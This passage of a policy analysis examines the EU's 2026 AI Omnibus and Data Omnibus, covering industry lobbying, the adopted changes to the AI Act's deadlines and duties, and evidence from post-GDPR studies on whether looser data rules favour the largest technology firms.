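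Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what industry associations had requested. Dot Europe, an association with Big Tech members, had asked that providers who justify treating a system as low-risk should not have to register it, and the Commission proposed exactly that. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include all the Big Tech companies, wanted pseudonymised data not to count as personal data in law when the recipient cannot reasonably re-identify people. CCIA, another Big Tech association, wanted legitimate interest confirmed in the GDPR as a ground for AI training.

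Other matches between lobbying requests and the Commission's proposals are looser than Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl suggest. They trace a proposed limit on people's right to see their own data to Google, which had asked for an exemption where answering a request would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission's text instead limits the right when a person abuses it for purposes other than data protection. This could hurt people whom Google's exemption would not have excluded, such as the Uber drivers who used access requests to contest automated dismissals. The two groups themselves conclude that insurers, rather than Big Tech, were probably decisive in the proposal to loosen the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions.

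The comparison omits industry requests that the Commission refused. CCIA wanted a higher computing threshold for models that pose "systemic risk", and complained in a statement quoted by Euronews on the day of the proposal that the Omnibus had missed the chance to raise it. Meta wanted to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act, but the Commission did not change the start date for the general-purpose duties. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish mandatory registration and its databases altogether. It also wanted the high-risk duties to wait until at least 12 months after the standards appeared, but the Commission set final dates that would apply even if the standards never arrived.

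A match shows that the Commission chose an option industry favoured, but not that the request caused the choice. The Commission had received many of the requests in replies to its own consultation on how to simplify its laws, so it would be odd if none of them appeared in the result. The Court's ruling on pseudonymised data, the late standards and Draghi's report are other possible causes. Measuring influence would require comparing the share of all industry requests that succeeded with the shares for consumer groups and small firms. Earlier drafts and meeting notes would also help. Of the two groups' examples, registration is the strongest evidence of influence, because the request was so specific and no court ruling or missing standard required the change.

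### How the AI Omnibus became law

Industry wanted more than a delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), published in February, called the delay "a necessary pause to enable real simplification". The association wanted legislators to settle the dates first and then consider, without time pressure, whether the Act worked in practice. This supports the suspicion, common among opponents of the delay, that postponement would lead to further cuts.

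Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the plenary approved it on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

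| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Linked to support tools, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Linked to support tools, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
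| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers removed the trigger that KI Bundesverband had criticised and made the Commission's latest possible start dates the fixed ones. This gave companies certainty, but the public could no longer benefit from the duties starting earlier if the standards were ready.

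They also restored part of what the Commission wanted to cut. Providers must still register systems that they judge not to be high-risk, but the entry no longer has to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. Anyone can therefore see which systems are exempted and which exemption the provider claims, but only an authority can demand the reasoning. They kept a weaker version of the literacy duty, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

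The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this was "strictly necessary". The Commission proposed to extend the permission to other AI systems and models, as Google had asked, and to require only that the use be "necessary". Parliament and the Council of the EU accepted the extension but restored the word "strictly". They also extended the lower fine ceilings to small mid-caps, except for breaches of the Act's bans.

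With some exceptions, the new law also gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise providers whose AI systems are built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The Commission gets similar powers over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Ireland's slow preparations, which ICCL had criticised, should therefore matter less for Big Tech's own chatbots if the AI Office has enough staff. The law's preamble states that it should, but does not provide the funding.

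Digital rights groups still judged the outcome harshly. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, acknowledged that lawmakers had rejected some of the most dangerous changes but said the law still rolled back fundamental rights protections. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) said the Commission should never have put the proposal forward and that the final text "emboldens industry lobbying". Parliament held that the Act's main provisions remained. They do remain in the text, but they will apply less fully to the systems that companies will now launch before December 2027.

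### Machinery and Siemens

The adopted law also contains a concession that the Commission had not proposed. It moves machinery from the first of the AI Act's two lists of regulated products to the second. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products on the first list, such as medical devices and lifts, alongside each product's own safety law. For products on the second list, such as cars and aircraft, almost nothing in the Act applies directly, and the EU has to write the AI requirements into the product law instead.

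The maker of a factory robot will therefore look mainly to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028 and protect people to a standard "consistent with" the AI Act. Parliament and the Council of the EU gave overlap between the two laws as the reason for the change. Following one law instead of two saves manufacturers effort and doesn't necessarily make the machines less safe. Whether this is simplification or deregulation depends on what the Commission writes. The requirements it must carry over include risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reports, but not the AI Act's duties for deployers, such as the factory owner. The Act's own fines will also no longer apply to these machines.

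The dispute over product laws held up the whole negotiation. CMS reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of disagreements over the annex that contains the two lists. E&E News reports that Siemens helped secure a rollback. This was probably the machinery change, which fits the company's business better than anything else in the law. Other European machine makers had the same interest, so the change can't be attributed to Siemens alone. But the most important concession that lawmakers added went to an industry in which Europe is strong, and a European company lobbied for looser rules.

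### The Data Omnibus in late 2026

The Data Omnibus has moved more slowly. Members of the European Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules, according to *Ranking* (2026), in which the Austrian privacy group noyb rated the amendments by their effect on privacy. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose country was chairing the Council, said the agreement maintained "high standards for data privacy", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

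The governments rejected the new definition of personal data, a substantial defeat for the Commission and the associations that had asked for the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation.

The governments sided with developers on AI training. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes their position as opening personal data to AI training and weakening data protection. noyb called it "digital expropriation" that creates "massive loopholes for AI". A month earlier, noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). Taken literally, that overstates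 the Commission's original proposal, which kept the balancing test and the right to object. His worry is still reasonable, because objecting after training does little about what the model has already learned.

Parliament is not known to have adopted its own position by early December 2026. It must adopt one before negotiating the final text with the Council. The GDPR's rules on personal data and AI training remain unchanged until Parliament and the Council agree.

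## Do looser rules favour the largest technology firms?

The claim that looser rules favour Big Tech rests mainly on unequal access to data. If Parliament follows the governments on AI training, every developer in Europe will get the same permission to use data, but a few companies already hold much of the user data, computing power and customers. Limits on data use therefore restrict these companies more than they restrict a start-up with little data, and lifting the limits widens their lead.

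There is no known statement by Shrishak himself on this argument. ICCL has made it repeatedly, mainly through Johnny Ryan, the director of Enforce. In ICCL's *Enforce’s recommendations to Ursula von der Leyen on Tech* (2024), Ryan and two co-authors proposed enforcing the GDPR fully against giant non-EU firms, so that European start-ups would have room to grow.

### The case that looser rules entrench Big Tech

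A year later, Ryan made the argument more fully with Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025) uses Meta as its main example. They cite US court documents as showing that Meta uses information from one service, such as a social network, to support unrelated parts of its business. The GDPR bars companies from automatically reusing data for an unrelated purpose. Riekeles and Ryan argue that Meta's breach of this rule has helped it extend its dominance from one market to the next. They predicted that the AI training clause would let Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI "legitimise years of ill-gotten data gains".

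They were working from leaked drafts, and the published clause does not go that far. It keeps the balancing test and does not excuse unlawful collection. Still, a company that already holds the data, however it got the data, has a head start in using any new permission.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that where amendments create uncertainty or loopholes, companies with more lawyers and money can exploit them better. It quotes the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as warning against "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents". It also breaks down the Commission's savings estimates. Ending the registration of exempted AI systems would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, which is too little to help a start-up compete with Google. The estimate for dropping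 the AI literacy duty was much larger, at €222.75 million a year, but it covers companies of every size.

In interviews with Jahangir (2025) for *What’s Behind Europe’s Push to “Simplify” Tech Regulation?*, Aline Blankertz of the campaign group Rebalance Now said the AI Act's vaguely defined exemption for open-source models ultimately benefits the firms that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, is meant to constrain. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepted simpler reporting for small businesses but added, "don't gut the rules."

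Others predict the same winners but offer less evidence. In Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025), the trade union researcher Aida Ponce Del Castillo expects large US providers to gain most because European firms attract far less investment. The Balanced Economy Project's *Digital omnibus package set to further amplify Big Tech’s dominance in Europe* lists the weakened protections but does not measure their effect on competition.

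*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes a different claim, that Europe would gain little from looser rules. The EU's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. From 2013 to 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the US, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU. In 2024, European industry paid more than twice as much for electricity as Chinese industry did. China's best models are close behind America's, even though China's rules are strict and change often.

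The research figures add to the evidence that Europe fell behind before these laws existed, though they cannot show how much the laws hold it back today. The Chinese comparison, which Riekeles and Ryan also use, is weaker, because China's AI companies have state support and a home market largely closed to American rivals. There is also a tension between Bruegel's argument and ICCL's. If regulation has only a marginal effect on how technology companies perform, loosening it should not help Big Tech much either. Bruegel does not say that it would, and concedes that regulation can favour concentration by burdening small companies disproportionately.

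### The fixed-cost objection

That concession is central to the opposing case, which starts from Draghi's point about the fixed costs of compliance. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) makes the same point on behalf of European AI companies. The forum brings together 13 national associations with more than 3,000 members, including start-ups and larger companies. It said that preparing a high-risk system for the AI Act can cost tens of thousands of euros, and that founders and engineers do the paperwork because their companies have no legal department. It warned that this "risks consolidating market power among large incumbents". ICCL also fears that large incumbents will gain market power, but it draws the opposite conclusion about loosening the rules.

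The forum asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months and more freedom to reuse personal data for AI training and testing. It also asked the Commission to stop requiring registration of exempted systems, a month before the Commission proposed doing so. Dot Europe, the association with Big Tech members, had made the same request in wording that matches the Commission's, but that match is weaker evidence of Big Tech's influence because the forum asked for the same change. Much of the forum's list is simplification in the strict sense, such as a single impact assessment that satisfies both the GDPR and the AI Act, and a single report for each security incident.

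Estimates of the cost are rough. The open letter *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity* (2026), from the employers' lobby BusinessEurope, cites Draghi's report for GDPR costs of up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized firm and up to €10 million for a larger one. These amounts would be 1% of revenue for a firm with a turnover of €50 million and 0.01% for one with a turnover of €100 billion. They are upper limits, though, and the local bookshops and gyms that the letter mentions will pay far less.

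Uncertainty about the rules may matter more than paperwork. Martens (2025), in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, also for Bruegel, calls the AI training clause overdue. National privacy regulators had interpreted the GDPR differently, and he says this delayed several advanced models in the EU by nearly a year. The clause matters particularly to speakers of small languages, because developers lack enough text in those languages without social media posts. But Martens expects the AI Omnibus to prolong uncertainty by adding guidelines that will be out of date when they appear. He would rather let developers experiment, because he thinks bad models lose customers before regulators can act. That works poorly for hiring software, because the employer is the customer and a rejected applicant cannot switch to a competitor.

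Looser rules could also favour Big Tech and still benefit Europe. Most European companies buy AI rather than develop it, and they lose when a supplier holds back its best model. The law firm Linklaters compares a Europe that shelters its small technology companies behind strict rules to the Amish, who live contentedly without modern technology. The comparison is unfair to people who only want existing law enforced, but it separates the question of who sells AI in Europe from the question of whether Europeans are better off with it, which the debate often treats as one.

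### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on strict rules and market power comes from the weeks after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies, or vendors, that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They combined the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world, and had more than 27,000 sites after removing duplicates. Their software visited each site as if from France and recorded every vendor the site contacted. It did this once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December.

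A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each vendor's percentage share of all the links between sites and vendors, then added the squares. The resulting index runs from near zero, for many tiny vendors, to 10,000, for a monopoly. It rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both values are low because the calculation treats very different services as one market, but the index also rose 25% within advertising alone.

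Google and Facebook account for the increase. Without them the index would have fallen by 6%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Both companies also lost websites, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% of sites to 45.0%, but their smaller competitors lost more.

The effect may have been short-lived. By the end of 2018 overall concentration was back at its earlier level, although advertising remained 6% more concentrated. The GDPR also changed how American sites behaved, so Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison and trust their short-run results more than the later ones. They measured how many sites used each vendor, but not prices or profits.

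*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) helps with one of these weaknesses because it followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it. It too found that every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively little and gained market share, notably in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites changed more than popular ones.

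The pattern was different in mobile apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the same few tracking companies were about as common in UK Android apps after the law as before it, though even there, trackers based in Germany and the Netherlands declined slightly.

Reviews of the research mostly support the GDPR's critics. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes from the website studies that small firms are at a growing disadvantage. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* quotes a survey of the economic literature, which reports that studies have "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms, along with some real gains in privacy. In the Centre for European Reform's *Making the EU's digital regulatory reset count*, the trade adviser Hannes Berggren cites an estimate that profit margins at data-intensive EU firms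 grew 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their US counterparts after the GDPR. That estimate does not compare small firms with large ones.

What happened in 2018 does not fit the simplest version of the claim, that strict rules restrain the largest firms and loose ones free them. But loosening the GDPR now would not necessarily reverse the effect, because a website that settled on Google eight years ago has little reason to go back to a smaller vendor, which may no longer exist.

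### The text or its enforcement

ICCL blames weak enforcement for Big Tech's position. Its 2023 report found that eight large technology companies accounted for 87% of cross-border complaints to the Irish regulator (Silicon Republic, *GDPR measures are ‘failing’ to reign in Big Tech, report claims*, 2023). The regulator resolved 83% of cross-border complaints amicably, and its European counterparts overruled 75% of its investigation decisions because they wanted tougher action. In the industry that Johnson and colleagues studied, no EU regulator imposed a fine until the end of 2020.

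But weak enforcement cannot explain the initial rise in concentration. Three quarters of the fall in vendors came within days of the deadline, before regulators had time to enforce the law strictly or laxly. Websites were reacting to the text of the law and the threat of fines. The lack of fines may help explain why they later added vendors again. More attention from regulators does not seem to have helped small vendors either, since concentration lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had criticised most.

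The GDPR's text and its enforcement together offer the best explanation. The GDPR restricts sharing data between companies and reusing data within one company. Small vendors depend on sharing, which is easy to see from outside, as the study showed. Reuse inside Google or Meta is hard to see, and regulators did little about it in 2018. The restriction on sharing therefore hurt small companies at once, while the restriction on reuse, which would have hurt the largest companies, mostly did not take effect. This supports ICCL's demand for enforcement, provided that regulators target how large companies reuse data internally.

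Riekeles and Ryan go too far when they say that enforcing this one principle would "effectively break up" every giant US technology firm. In 2019, Germany's competition authority imposed a similar restriction, barring Facebook from combining data from different sources without users' consent. It closed the case in 2024 after the company, by then called Meta, gave users more control. Meta was not broken up, because a company can often keep combining data if its users agree.

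### Sorting the proposals

Suppose that complying with a rule costs every company €200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns €2 million and 0.0001% for one that earns €200 billion. Removing the cost could decide whether the small firm survives but would make almost no difference to the large one.

Now suppose that the small firm has 30,000 users, the large one has 300 million, and a new rule lets both train AI on their users' data. If each user's data are worth €1 a year, the small firm gains €30,000 and the large one €300 million. The small firm still gains more as a share of revenue, 1.5% against 0.15%. The case against the rule therefore depends on data being worth more in bulk. That is plausible for general-purpose models, since nobody can train one on the data of 30,000 people. But 30,000 users may be enough for a specialised product, such as appointment software for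 dentists.

| Proposal | Likely to gain most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single portal for incident reports | Small firms | Removes a roughly fixed cost |
| Simpler documentation and lower fine ceilings for small mid-caps | Mid-sized firms | Big Tech is too large to qualify |
| AI training on a company's own users' data | Dominant firms | They have the most users |
| AI training on public web data | Unclear | Newcomers can use it too, but need computing power |
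| Narrower definition of personal data | Unclear | Eases sharing for small vendors, but also for data brokers |
| Later high-risk duties | Unclear | Depends on who sells the systems |

The Commission put both kinds of training data under one clause, although they affect competition differently. A developer such as Mistral has far fewer users than Meta and relies more heavily on the public web. Meta has trained on its adult European users' public posts since May 2025, after a Cologne court refused to stop it. It therefore needs the clause less than a start-up that cannot afford such a lawsuit. But a platform can block competitors from collecting its users' posts while using them itself.

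The narrower definition of personal data, which the governments have since rejected, is the proposal whose effect on the largest firms is hardest to judge. Linklaters quotes noyb's Max Schrems as saying that the package had "no benefits for European SMEs". But the 2018 studies suggest that restricting the flow of data between companies helped Google, and the narrower definition would have loosened that restriction. It might have helped small advertising companies compete but harmed the people whose data they exchanged.

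The delay to the high-risk duties helps Big Tech less than the delay's opponents suggest, because it does not change the duties for general-purpose models. It mainly helps companies that sell hiring software, credit scoring or medical devices, many of which are small or European. It also favours established companies outside Big Tech, because of the exemption for systems already on the market. A start-up that launches CV-ranking software in January 2028 will have to meet requirements that its established competitors can avoid. Companies that prepared early may also be at a disadvantage because, as the Jacques Delors Centre points out, they may already have paid to comply with rules that were due in August 2026.
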